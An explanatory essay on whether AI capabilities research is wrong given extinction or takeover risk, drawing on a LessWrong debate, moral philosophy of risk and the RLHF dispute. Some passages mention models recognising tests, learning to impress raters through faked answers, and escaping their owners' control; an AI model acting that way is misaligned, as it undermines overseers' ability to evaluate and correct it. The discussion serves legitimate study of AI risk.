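# Is AI capabilities research bad in itself if AI could cause human extinction or takeover?

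## The debate in which the question was raised

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems believe that AI could end humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. All three companies continued to build AI systems. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down if necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In their letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz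 reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they described a real risk that AI would become too capable for anyone to understand or control.

That September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic and stayed, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In the text that the Hindustan Times printed in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Coxon anticipated the obvious reply: if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?

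Critics tend to answer that the builders are confused or acting in bad faith. Coxon, for example, thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. Among those who suspect bad faith, some take the warnings for advertising meant to make the products seem all-powerful, as Huamani (2026) noted in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Analysts who spoke to the Associated Press for *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) thought the companies, which were soon to sell shares to the public, also wanted public favour and a hand in writing their own rules. Harsher critics accept that the danger is real and condemn those who warn of it for building the technology anyway. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, more than 1,000 signatures on a statement it had organised against Anthropic. The signers object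 that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). One signer, the physicist Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about extinction in public while driving the race in private.

The advertising theory doesn't fit Coxon well. He gave up his job, and he wrote that senior people in the industry play down their fears to the press but voice them in private. Nobody else can check his account of these conversations, but it is some evidence against the view that the fear is an act. Tegmark's complaint is about conduct, so Coxon's account doesn't answer it.

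In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic concedes that it occupies a "peculiar position", developing a technology it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. It describes this as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. A person could make that bet as a lesser evil while believing that every advance in AI does some harm. A more radical view is that making AI more capable may not be harmful, even if AI might kill everyone. A commenter proposed this in 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, underneath a debate in which neither side had considered it.

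### Two kinds of research

The answer depends on the kind of work. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, for instance through better training methods or larger models. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, as the Greek outlet insider.gr explained in *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. A better pretraining method produces a more capable model for the same money.

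*Safety research* aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophe, whether or not it also makes the systems more useful. Much of it concerns *alignment*, the match between an AI system's aims and what its designers or users intend. For example, Hubinger's team tries to demonstrate ways in which Anthropic's own alignment methods could fail.

Coxon and Hubinger had the same employer, so a judgment about capabilities research does not automatically apply to everyone who works at a *frontier AI company*, a company that trains the most capable models of its time. People in this debate also call these companies "labs", "scaling labs" or "AI capabilities companies".

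The debate concerns two feared outcomes. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Takeover* here means that AI systems control the world and people cannot regain control, though some or all of humanity might survive.

### The Pace–Chan debate

In August 2024 Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, and Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, debated whether it is ethical to work at AI capabilities companies. That month the careers charity 80,000 Hours published a revised version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024). The charity had grown more worried about such jobs over the previous year, and summed up its view as "it's complicated".

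Pace and Chan explain at the start of *Debate* that they took positions at random, Pace for and Chan against, and spent about an hour and three quarters looking for the strongest arguments they could find. They drafted each round at the same time, so neither saw the other's opening statement before writing his own. About twenty minutes of spoken questioning followed, then written rebuttals. Chan cut his last rebuttal because he felt it mostly repeated what he had already written.

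A reader asked in the comments why anyone would debate this way instead of stating what they actually believe. One reply was that the exercise is more for the debaters than the audience, since arguing for a view they do not hold is practice in stepping outside their own. Another described how both participants first take a fifteen-minute walk to think about the subject, before they know which side they will have to defend. The opening statements therefore contain the best arguments Pace and Chan could find in an afternoon, and readers cannot take them as a record of what either thought.

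Pace wrote that he was granting, for both debaters, that the companies "are risking either extinction or takeover by an ~eternal alien dictatorship". The tilde means "roughly", and the phrase suggests permanent rule by minds that do not share human aims. The debaters therefore did not have to argue about how likely these outcomes were, and neither could defend the companies by calling the fear exaggerated.

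Pace then set out what he called the standard argument against his own side:

1. It is bad to cause an existential failure for humanity.
2. These companies have a direct mechanism by which that may happen.
3. Therefore one should not work for them.

He thought this argument was strong and claimed only that it had exceptions. He proposed four kinds of exception, and Chan replied that almost nobody in real life meets their conditions. By the first rebuttal, both agreed that joining could be right in principle, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about how often it is right in practice.

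### Josh H's objection

Several readers thought the debaters had missed something. The longest comment thread was about the point that if careful people refuse to join the most careful company, a less careful one may win the race. This is a reason to join despite the harm, but it doesn't dispute the standard argument's view of the work. Pace replied that a team merely looking for a way to prevent the disaster still lends its effort and reputation to the project that threatens to cause it.

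A user called Josh H objected that both sides of the debate were implicitly agreeing that capabilities research is bad. The text supports this. Pace treats a job at one of these companies as wrong unless some special reason excuses it. Chan dismisses the safety work done there as "likely to just be capabilities anyways", which counts against the work only if capabilities research is bad. Pace never denies that the work does harm, and this omission is more telling because sides were drawn at random and his task was to find the best case for taking such a job. Denying the harm would have been the most direct case, so either he thought that argument was hopeless or it did not occur to him.

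Josh H then argued that even if the companies risk causing extinction or takeover, it does not follow that capabilities research is bad, because whether it is bad also depends on what it takes to make AI safe.

He placed the possibilities on a spectrum from complete separation of safety and capabilities research to complete convergence. The real world's position on this spectrum is its degree of *entanglement*, meaning how far progress in safety depends on, or comes with, progress in capabilities.

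At the separate end, which he calls orthogonal, researchers could fully solve AI safety without ever making AI more capable, using only theory or experiments on existing systems. At the convergent end, the two problems are the same. His example is an AI that successfully follows humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI safety term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Working out how to build that AI would be the same task as working out how to build one that can do any other arbitrarily complicated thing.

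Hubinger's job shows why the matter is hard to settle by reasoning alone. His team tests alignment methods on trained models, so it depends on work like Coxon's to produce them. But that does not mean the team will need *more capable* models next year than it has now. A believer in separation could accept that stress-testing requires trained models and still maintain that existing ones offer decades of useful study.

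Josh H thought the truth probably lay somewhere between the two extremes. He considered it highly unlikely that pure theory could guarantee safe AI, because without advances in capabilities researchers wouldn't have an accurate enough picture of what a generally intelligent machine is. He also doubted full convergence, the view that greater capability automatically brings safety, because he didn't think safety was as simple as making a sufficiently smart AI and telling it to please be safe. If full convergence were true, it would be hard to see why AI would threaten extinction at all, so people who accept that danger are unlikely to hold this view and mostly disagree about the positions in between.

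He then concluded, "The degree of entanglement dictates the degree to which capabilities research is intrinsically bad." Near the separate end, it is fairly easy to tell good research from bad, and he was content for society to shame people who do the bad kind and discourage them with social and legal incentives. Near the convergent end, some capabilities research is necessary for safety. If society condemned it, conscientious researchers would leave and people who do not care about safety would do most of the work. He would prefer the leading companies to employ brilliant, safety-minded researchers who advance both safety and capabilities.

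That last case contains two separate claims. The first is that safety needs some capabilities research, which is a claim about how the research works. The second is that stigma would drive away the wrong people, which is a claim about how people respond to blame and depends on the work going on without them. Either could be true and the other false. Someone could also accept that safety needs some capabilities research and still think the companies are making far more progress in capabilities, far faster, than safety research could use.

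Chan had said in his opening statement that much safety work is ambiguous and easy to classify as either safety or capabilities research. He took this as a warning that people who join a company for the sake of safety will end up doing capabilities research with a clear conscience. Josh H took much the same ambiguity as a reason to doubt that the capabilities research was wrong.

Finally, he suspected that disagreement over whether capabilities research is bad is the real *crux* for "some or many" people who believe in AI risk and work at these companies anyway, meaning that changing their minds about it would change their conclusion. On his account, these people are not confused or dishonest, but picture the problem differently from safety researchers whose tradition treats safety and capabilities research as largely separate. His example of that tradition was the Machine Intelligence Research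 Institute, a nonprofit that took up the subject early. As he understood it, the institute's original philosophy allowed for a tremendous amount of safety research without any advance in capabilities.

He offered no survey or testimony to support this. Coxon later explained his colleagues' behavior at Anthropic differently, saying that they understood the stakes and were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Both explanations can be true, even of the same person.

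Josh H thought the answer depended entirely on where the world falls on this spectrum. He leaned towards the middle, but wrote that it was outside the scope of his comment to say which end the world is nearer to.

"Intrinsically" ordinarily means that a thing is bad whatever its circumstances, yet Josh H treats the badness of capabilities research as depending on how safety research works. What is he claiming, and what else would someone need to believe to conclude that building AI is wrong because it is dangerous? How much has safety research depended on more capable models? If it does depend on them, does it still matter how soon powerful AI arrives, or which company builds it first? Someone deciding whether to take a job has further questions about their own influence and who would replace them. Do any of these considerations explain why people who fear AI go to work on it, or do they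 have other reasons?

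## What "intrinsically bad" can mean, and what the argument leaves out

Someone who calls capabilities research bad could mean at least four things:

- It is *bad in itself*, as many people think pain is.
- It is *bad by default*: it always does some harm, though a good enough reason can outweigh the harm.
- It is *bad in expectation*: as things stand, it makes the future worse on average than the alternative would, when each outcome counts in proportion to its probability.
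- It is *wrong whatever the result*: people should not do it even if it turns out well.

The claim that capabilities research is bad in expectation needs different support from the claim that it is wrong whatever the result. If we expected a new training method to make AI safer, that would count against the first claim, but someone who holds the second could agree about the method and still think the work is wrong.

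### Bad in itself, or bad because of its effects

Philosophers often explain intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people is good because it satisfies their needs, and that may be good because it gives them pleasure. At some point the only answer left is that something "just is" good, and that thing has intrinsic value. The things before it have extrinsic value, which comes from their relation to something else.

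A critic might say capabilities research is bad because it may produce AI that nobody can control, and that such AI is bad because it might kill everyone. Most people wouldn't ask for a further reason why those deaths would be bad. On this account, the deaths are intrinsically bad and the research is extrinsically bad.

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something has intrinsic value by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would be good. We can apply this test to capabilities research by imagining a world that contains only a team of researchers who discover a cheaper way to train a model, and where nobody ever uses the method. It is hard to see what would be bad about that world. It might even be slightly good, since knowledge and the experience of achievement are both on the philosopher William Frankena's well-known list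 of intrinsic goods.

Moore's test may be too strict. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) argues that people often confuse two contrasts. One is between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from their relations to something else. The other is between ends and means. If these contrasts are separate, a thing could be valuable for its own sake because of its relations. One proposed example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. It would be an ordinary pen in an otherwise empty universe, but its history may make it worth preserving for its own sake.

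A critic of AI could use this idea to argue that working towards something that might kill everyone is bad for its own sake, even if no one ever builds it. Some people would feel the same way about designing instruments of torture. This view is coherent, but its holder would still have to explain why it covers a cheaper training method, which other people could use for a medical tool as easily as for a dangerous system.

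Josh H, by contrast, thinks the badness of capabilities research depends on how entangled it is with safety research. On his account, the same experiment is worse if theorists could have solved safety without it than if safety research cannot continue until someone runs it. Badness that depends on circumstances in this way is extrinsic.

His argument is stronger without the word "intrinsically". If capabilities research were bad in itself, entanglement couldn't make it less bad. It could only be a reason to do the research anyway, which is close to the position he was criticising. He probably meant that the research is bad as a kind of work, regardless of who does it or for which company.

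Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, comes closer to the strict claim. Klotz traces the danger to general intelligence itself, meaning flexible problem-solving across many domains, rather than to misalignment, as most writers on AI risk do. On this view, even a well-aligned *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI with this flexibility, would carry the danger. The evolutionary evidence is that horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already faces existential risks of its own making.

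This comparison is weak because it sets one young species against a whole group of related animals. That group was also chosen because it survived, when a great many unintelligent species have died out. Even if Klotz is right, the argument shows only that general intelligence is dangerous by nature. A poison is also dangerous by nature, but it is bad because of what it does to people. Klotz asks for caution and explicitly does not argue for abandoning AI research.

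People who advise against capabilities research usually have one of the other three claims in mind. For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities, and it published the 11 replies it received. This small, hand-picked group can't show how common each view is, but the replies show what informed people mean when they object.

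One respondent thought that speeding up capabilities was bad by default, or "all else equal", but that the benefits of a job could easily outweigh one engineer's usually small effect. Another judged published work on the main obstacles to AGI by its expected results, and thought it "probably net harmful, but not obviously so". A third, much harsher respondent thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being". *Deontological* theories judge acts by duties as well as, or instead of, results, so this person thought publishing both had bad results and violated a duty.

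Yet the harsh respondent wasn't saying that capabilities work is bad in itself, and neither was another who thought its main effect at present was to hasten "the destruction of everything". The first accepted people taking AI jobs at companies that keep their research closed and don't advance the most capable AI. The second allowed that a sufficiently careful team could do some capabilities work in private.

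The difference between "bad by default" and "bad in expectation" corresponds to a disagreement among philosophers about things with mixed effects. Some would call such a thing both good and bad as a means, because it has both good and bad effects. Others judge it by its total effect. Still others also count what a thing prevents, as when an aspirin stops a headache and does nothing else of value. This matters for AI because the main benefit people claim for safety research is that it would prevent a catastrophe.

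A judgment about expectation also has to be made before anyone knows the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of sending a very heavy load across a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, few people would say the decision was right. Similarly, capabilities research could be bad in expectation even if AI turns out well.

### The argument in full

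To get from the danger of AI to the conclusion that building it is wrong, a critic needs something like this:

1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction or takeover.
2. Capabilities research brings such AI nearer.
3. Bringing it nearer raises the total risk, compared with what would otherwise happen.
4. The benefits do not outweigh the added risk.
5. Therefore it is wrong to take part in capabilities research.

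The standard argument that Pace set out in the debate goes almost directly from (1) and (2) to (5). Pace accounts for the missing steps by allowing exceptions. For example, he would excuse someone with a concrete way to prevent the catastrophe from inside a company, and (3) may well be false for that person's work. This puts the burden of proof on researchers, who must show that they are exceptions, whereas in the longer version the critic must first show that the work raises the risk.

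The shared premise supplies only (1). Even if AI development is dangerous, it doesn't follow that more of it increases the danger. Similarly, surgery can kill a patient, but whether a particular operation makes death more likely depends on what would happen without it.

Arguments about extinction often establish only (1). In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A person could accept both premises without knowing whether slower progress would change the outcome. If destruction were certain whatever anyone did, capabilities research couldn't make it more likely. It could only make it happen sooner, which would be a serious but different harm.

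Appeals to precaution leave the same gap. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about how large it is. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious harm. This is a good answer to someone who demands proof of (1) before acting, but it is less useful when both sides accept (1) and disagree about which course is safer. The duty also falls on governments, so it doesn't settle what a researcher may do.

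Step (2) is much more clearly true of some capabilities research than of the rest. The respondent who judged net harm for 80,000 Hours singled out work on obstacles to AGI, especially cheaper training for large models that understand the world. Coxon's old field, pretraining, fits that description. The same respondent thought applying machine learning to an ordinary practical problem deserved much less scrutiny, even if people call it capabilities work. A critic who relies on (2) should therefore condemn a narrower range of work than the word "capabilities" suggests.

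Let *p* be the probability of extinction or takeover if some piece of research goes ahead, and *q* the probability if it does not. The shared premise implies that *p* is greater than zero, but step (3) requires *p* to be greater than *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *q* is 12%. Then AI is still extremely dangerous, but the research makes catastrophe less likely. We can't tell from an estimate of the overall danger, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, whether *p* is greater than *q*.

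Biologists have had a similar dispute. In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one based mainly in the United States, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Defenders and critics of the experiments could agree that a bird flu able to spread easily between people might cause a terrible pandemic, and that the experiments brought such a virus nearer, but they disagreed about whether the experiments raised the total risk. Defenders said the results would show health officials which mutations to watch for in wild viruses and help them prepare vaccines. Critics said an accident could start a pandemic, and that safer experiments could provide much of the same knowledge. The US government paused funding for some research of this kind in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017.

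In one respect AI is an easier case for the critics. Flu viruses mutate whether or not anyone studies them, so biologists who hold back don't escape the danger. But no natural process builds AI, so *q* would be close to zero if everyone stopped permanently. Anyone who denies (3) for AI therefore has to argue that other people will carry on, or that a pause would end with someone building powerful AI under worse conditions. The next three sections examine the evidence for and against such claims.

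Step (4) brings in everything else that AI might do for people. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *B* the value of the research's other effects, compared with doing without it. The research is bad in expectation when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*.

If *B* is positive and the research does not raise the risk, the left side is zero or negative and the research is not bad in expectation. If the research does raise the risk, the result depends on how bad extinction would be. People who think extinction would destroy an enormous future will set *L* so high that even a tiny increase in risk outweighs the benefits, so their conclusion depends almost entirely on (3).

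Critics of expected value think it allows too little caution about large disasters. Expected value favours a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die over a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies, because the average number of deaths is half as large. Someone might reasonably accept the second risk in order to rule out the larger disaster. People with this attitude will give extra weight to avoiding extinction, which strengthens the case for whichever course makes extinction less likely, but they still need to know which course that is.

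Step (5) also moves from a claim about a field of research to a claim about a person. Even if the field does harm, someone deciding whether to join it has to consider what difference their own work would make.

### Risking people's lives without their consent

A critic might try to avoid these comparisons. In February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that governments were allowing private companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). He was blaming governments, but the analogy also suggests an argument against the companies.

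Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, the victim never finds out and nobody is harmed, yet the act plainly wronged the victim. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and a court could rightly punish it. Smith takes these as signs that the act infringed a right, and a natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others.

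According to this argument, AI companies do the same to about eight billion people, almost none of whom have agreed to it. On Hubinger's estimate, the danger is close to that of one loaded chamber in six. Each of those people would then have a complaint even if AI turns out well. Large benefits to others would not answer that complaint, just as the man with the revolver could not excuse himself by giving a fortune to charity whenever the gun failed to fire. He also could not excuse himself by saying that someone else would have pulled the trigger. If this is right, a critic can infer (5) from (1) and (2) without (3) or (4).

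In the debate, Chan offered a different argument, which he called deontological, that the world would be better if people didn't do things they thought were bad. But he recommends this rule at least partly for its results. It also applies only to people who already think capabilities research is bad, so it doesn't apply to the researchers Josh H had in mind. The argument from consent applies to them whatever they think of their work.

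The usual objection is that many ordinary activities put other people at risk. Decker applies this to AGI in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, a conversation might pass on the flu, and someone playing outside might even catch a disease that ends humanity. Decker thinks a deontologist would find it hard to oppose AGI without hypocrisy.

The objection succeeds against an absolute right not to be put at risk. Smith points out that making toast carries a minute chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and nobody has a right to have their neighbours give up toast. But the objection doesn't show that every risk is acceptable. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, accepts that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict people's freedom, but insists that a rights-based ethics cannot treat imposing risk as generally unobjectionable.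 Critics of AI need a way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

The obvious way to decide which risks are wrong to impose is by size, but a simple cut-off has strange results. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-500,000 chance of death. A man picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, and pulls the trigger on someone for fun. The risk to his victim is 1 in 600,000, which is under the limit, but what he does is still outrageous. A cut-off for each victim also makes it too easy to justify imposing small risks on many people. Someone who tips poison into a river might give each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is nearly two in three.

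These problems matter little for the AI industry as a whole if the danger is near 10%. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person faces the full probability, and 10% is 50,000 times the limit of 1 in 500,000. The problems matter more for a single researcher. Suppose one person's work raised the probability of extinction by one in a million. The added risk to each person would be small, but across eight billion people it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. The river example suggests that the small risk to each person does little to excuse the work.

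A researcher might reply that they don't intend to endanger anyone. Some philosophers suggest that intention explains the difference between the revolver and the toaster. Smith answers with the example of a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play low-risk roulette on his neighbour in return for toast. The man only wants breakfast and doesn't want to endanger his neighbour, but that hardly makes his conduct any better. A researcher who does the work only for the salary or the interesting problems would be open to the same criticism.

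Smith thinks the solution is to distinguish two kinds of risk, one based on how probable the harm is and the other on how normal it would be. A revolver that fires when someone pulls the trigger is working normally, while a toaster that burns down a house has usually malfunctioned. This helps explain why critics and builders of AI find different comparisons natural. AI resembles the revolver if catastrophe is what happens by default when people build powerful AI with present methods. It is more like the toaster, though far more dangerous, if catastrophe would take a series of unusual failures. The shared premise is compatible with either possibility.

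The encyclopedia entry on risk suggests another test, reciprocity. One person may drive through a town because others may do the same, and they all benefit from a fair system of taking such risks. AI development fits this test badly because a handful of companies choose the risk for everyone, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. Most of humanity might share in better medicine and greater wealth, but that wouldn't give them a say in the decision.

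Requiring everyone's consent would be too demanding, because any resident could then veto all driving in their town, and one determined opponent could block AI research forever. Approval through governments is a more realistic form of consent, so Russell's complaint about governments is important. If governments with a real mandate from their citizens approved and supervised the research, the objection would be much weaker. So even on this argument, whether capabilities research is wrong depends on circumstances, and it could be wrong regardless of its outcome without being bad in itself.

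The hardest problem for the argument is that whether imposing a risk is justified depends on the alternatives. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who cannot consent, even if the operation carries a serious risk of death, because the patient is in more danger without it. The man with the revolver has no such defence, since his victim would be safe if he put the gun away. Whether an AI company is more like the surgeon or the gunman depends on whether its work lowers the danger people would otherwise face, which is the same question as in step (3).

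But the surgeon also has training that others can check, and acts for the patient's benefit. AI companies stand to make a great deal of money from the work they are judging, and the people at risk, unlike the surgeon's patient, cannot choose someone else. The companies should therefore need much stronger evidence that their work lowers the total risk than they would if they were risking only their own lives.

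## How far safety research depends on capabilities research

A company could argue that its work lowers the total risk because safety researchers need better AI. They might need stronger systems to study or to do some of the research. Josh H's case for capabilities research relies on arguments like these.

People also call the two fields entangled because safety research tends to make AI more useful. But that is an effect of safety research on capabilities, so it doesn't show that safety depends on more capable AI. If a safety technique helps a company sell its products, that may still be a reason to worry about the technique.

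### Learning from stronger systems

In the 2022 LessWrong post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a former AI strategy researcher asked why nobody discussed the idea that capabilities research helps safety, even to reject it. The researcher had left the field because so much of the work depended on guesses about what AGI would look like, and one wrong guess might make a whole paper worthless.

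The post's main evidence was the rise of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that most current AI uses. The nonprofit Redwood Research was then running safety experiments on language models, which it could not have done before such models existed. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, produced confident nonsense when people asked it questions it could not answer. This gave safety researchers a concrete example of something like deception. It also gave capabilities researchers a reason to work on the problem, since customers want accurate answers.

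Several readers replied that building a system is a poor way to understand it. One compared AI experiments to trying out a new engine design and finding that it runs surprisingly well, which teaches the designer very little. The designer would learn far more by opening the engine and filling it with sensors. The 2022 thread also contains the obvious answer, that an engine has to exist before anyone can put sensors in it.

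Another reader pointed out that engineers in the nineteenth century built good engines without internal sensors, and thought they could do so because they had a general theory of the kind that AI researchers lack. But the history of that theory supports the original post, because Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, more than a century after the first practical steam engines. On the other hand, steam engineers could learn from boiler explosions, whereas nobody will be left to work out a theory of AI if the first serious failure of a powerful AI kills everyone.

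People who want to do the theory first can also point to questions that don't require any particular machine, such as what it would mean, mathematically, for an agent to have a goal and still let people correct it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on such problems. Good theory might also show researchers which kinds of AI to avoid building, but that would help only if they found the theory before somebody built those systems.

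Even this work was not completely separate from capabilities. The institute kept some of its research private, partly because it feared that a better theory of intelligent agents would help other people build them.

Hubinger's team needs trained models, but not necessarily better ones than it already has. A reader of the 2022 post thought the case for more capable models had been stronger in the past, and that safety researchers already had plenty to do with existing language models. Models have improved a lot since then, so this argument should be stronger now.

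But some problems appear only, or much more clearly, in stronger systems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Researchers who want to study how a model behaves when it recognises a test need a model that can do so. The same ability makes every other safety test less reliable, so it is unclear whether this research justifies building such a model.

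### Safety research that makes AI more useful

The best-known dispute about safety research that improves capabilities is over *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Paul Christiano, whom 80,000 Hours describes as a co-inventor of the method, developed it as a step towards alignment. It also made language models much better at following instructions, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

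By the time ChatGPT became popular, critics thought RLHF had done more to start a commercial race than to make AI safe. Christiano defended the research in January 2023. He had always expected simple RLHF to have serious problems, since people can't reliably judge the consequences of everything a powerful AI does. But the more ambitious methods he wanted to try also train AI on expensive human judgments, so researchers had to get the basic version working before they could address its failures.

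He also doubted that RLHF had sped AI up much. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. In his view, if safety researchers had held it back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF was progress in alignment.

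Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. Christiano replied that direct comparisons showed only a modest benefit from RLHF over simpler training. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could easily talk to it and because most people had not noticed how good language models already were.

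Neither Christiano nor his critic could test what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF. Christiano's claim that RLHF improved the technology only modestly is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. If ChatGPT's popularity brought in a lot of investment, even a modest improvement might have mattered by making the product pleasant enough to become popular.

Another criticism is that RLHF may improve safety less than it seems to. Raters reward answers that look good to them. Those answers are usually correct, but with enough training a model may learn to produce whatever impresses the rater. The 2022 post raised this problem, and a reader objected that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that no one is really friendly, since people also reward one another for seeming friendly. The objection shows that rewarding appearances doesn't always lead to faking, but it doesn't show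 that RLHF avoids it, and someone looking only at a model's answers may be unable to tell.

Other safety methods have similar side effects. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a judge, so that people could supervise AI on questions too hard for them to answer alone. In one of their experiments, debate also made the judge more accurate at classifying images. A tool that finds mistakes in AI-written answers can catch bad behaviour, but a company can also use it to produce better training data.

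Safety research can also speed up the use of AI. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby. If researchers fix the robot, the company can sell it and will have more money and confidence to build the next one. This is good if the visible failures have the same causes as the catastrophic ones. It could be disastrous if the fix removes the visible failures but leaves a different, hidden danger, because the company would then deploy a dangerous system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

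### Whether there are two kinds of research at all

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks these examples show a confusion in the debate. In his view, alignment and capability are mainly properties of AI systems, and people become confused when they use the words to classify research.

Research is hard to sort into safety and capabilities, partly because nobody can reliably predict what it will lead to. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all life. A breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may consider most existing safety research useless or harmful, while an optimist may approve of the same work. Much AI research belongs in neither category, because it improves performance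 on a narrow task and adds little to our understanding of more general systems.

Ngo proposes two other questions about a piece of research. The first is whether it concerns a system's worst or average behaviour. The second is whether it helps people understand what happens inside the system or only makes the system work. He puts making models larger at the capabilities end, because it is an engineering project that improves average performance. Mathematical work on the nature of agents is at the alignment end, and RLHF is somewhere in between.

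Asking about worst behaviour helps separate work that commercial pressure already supports from work that it tends to neglect. Every programmer could in principle write secure software, but in practice it usually takes a team whose main job is security. Similarly, an AI company has a strong reason to fix a failure that annoys customers daily, but a weaker reason to look for one that might happen once, years later.

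Alignment and capability are distinct properties of an AI system, because alignment concerns what the system is trying to do. Someone might go further than Ngo and deny the distinction even in systems, since a more powerful chip can help a model give people the answers they want, which sounds like alignment. But the chip doesn't change what the model is trying to do. A person can be brilliant at planning, science and business and have no compassion. An AI like that might be very profitable until it could escape its owners' control.

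So the distinction between safety and capabilities makes sense for AI systems, although it is often a bad guide to research. We can ask how much safety knowledge people gain from more time and how much they gain from more capable AI without classifying every project as safety or capabilities research.

### What speed costs in a simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured any of its quantities. Let *S* be how much people know about making AI safe when powerful AI arrives:

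*S* = *aT* + *bC*.

Here *T* is the number of years until powerful AI arrives, and *a* is the safety knowledge people gain each year without any new capabilities. *C* is how capable AI is when it arrives, and *b* is the safety knowledge people gain from each unit of capability. Suppose *C* is 100 and faster capabilities research cuts *T* from ten years to eight.

| How safety research works | *a* | *b* | *S* after 10 years | *S* after 8 years |
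|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from capabilities | 10 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Partly entangled | 6 | 0.4 | 100 | 88 |
| Fully entangled | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

In the partly entangled case, for example, ten years give 6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 units of safety knowledge, and eight years give 6 × 8 + 0.4 × 100 = 88.

This seems to support Josh H, since the loss from speed shrinks as entanglement grows. But even full entanglement would only make speed harmless rather than beneficial, because the world would reach the same level of capability and learn the same things from it, only sooner.

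The model also shows a problem with putting entanglement on a single spectrum. Capability at arrival is the same in both cases, so *bC* is too, and the loss from having two fewer years is always 2*a*. Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 1. Safety research now benefits greatly from better AI, but going faster still loses 20 units, the same as when *b* was zero, although this is a smaller share of the total (20 out of 200). To defend faster research, someone therefore has to show that *a* is small, because a large *b* does not reduce the loss.

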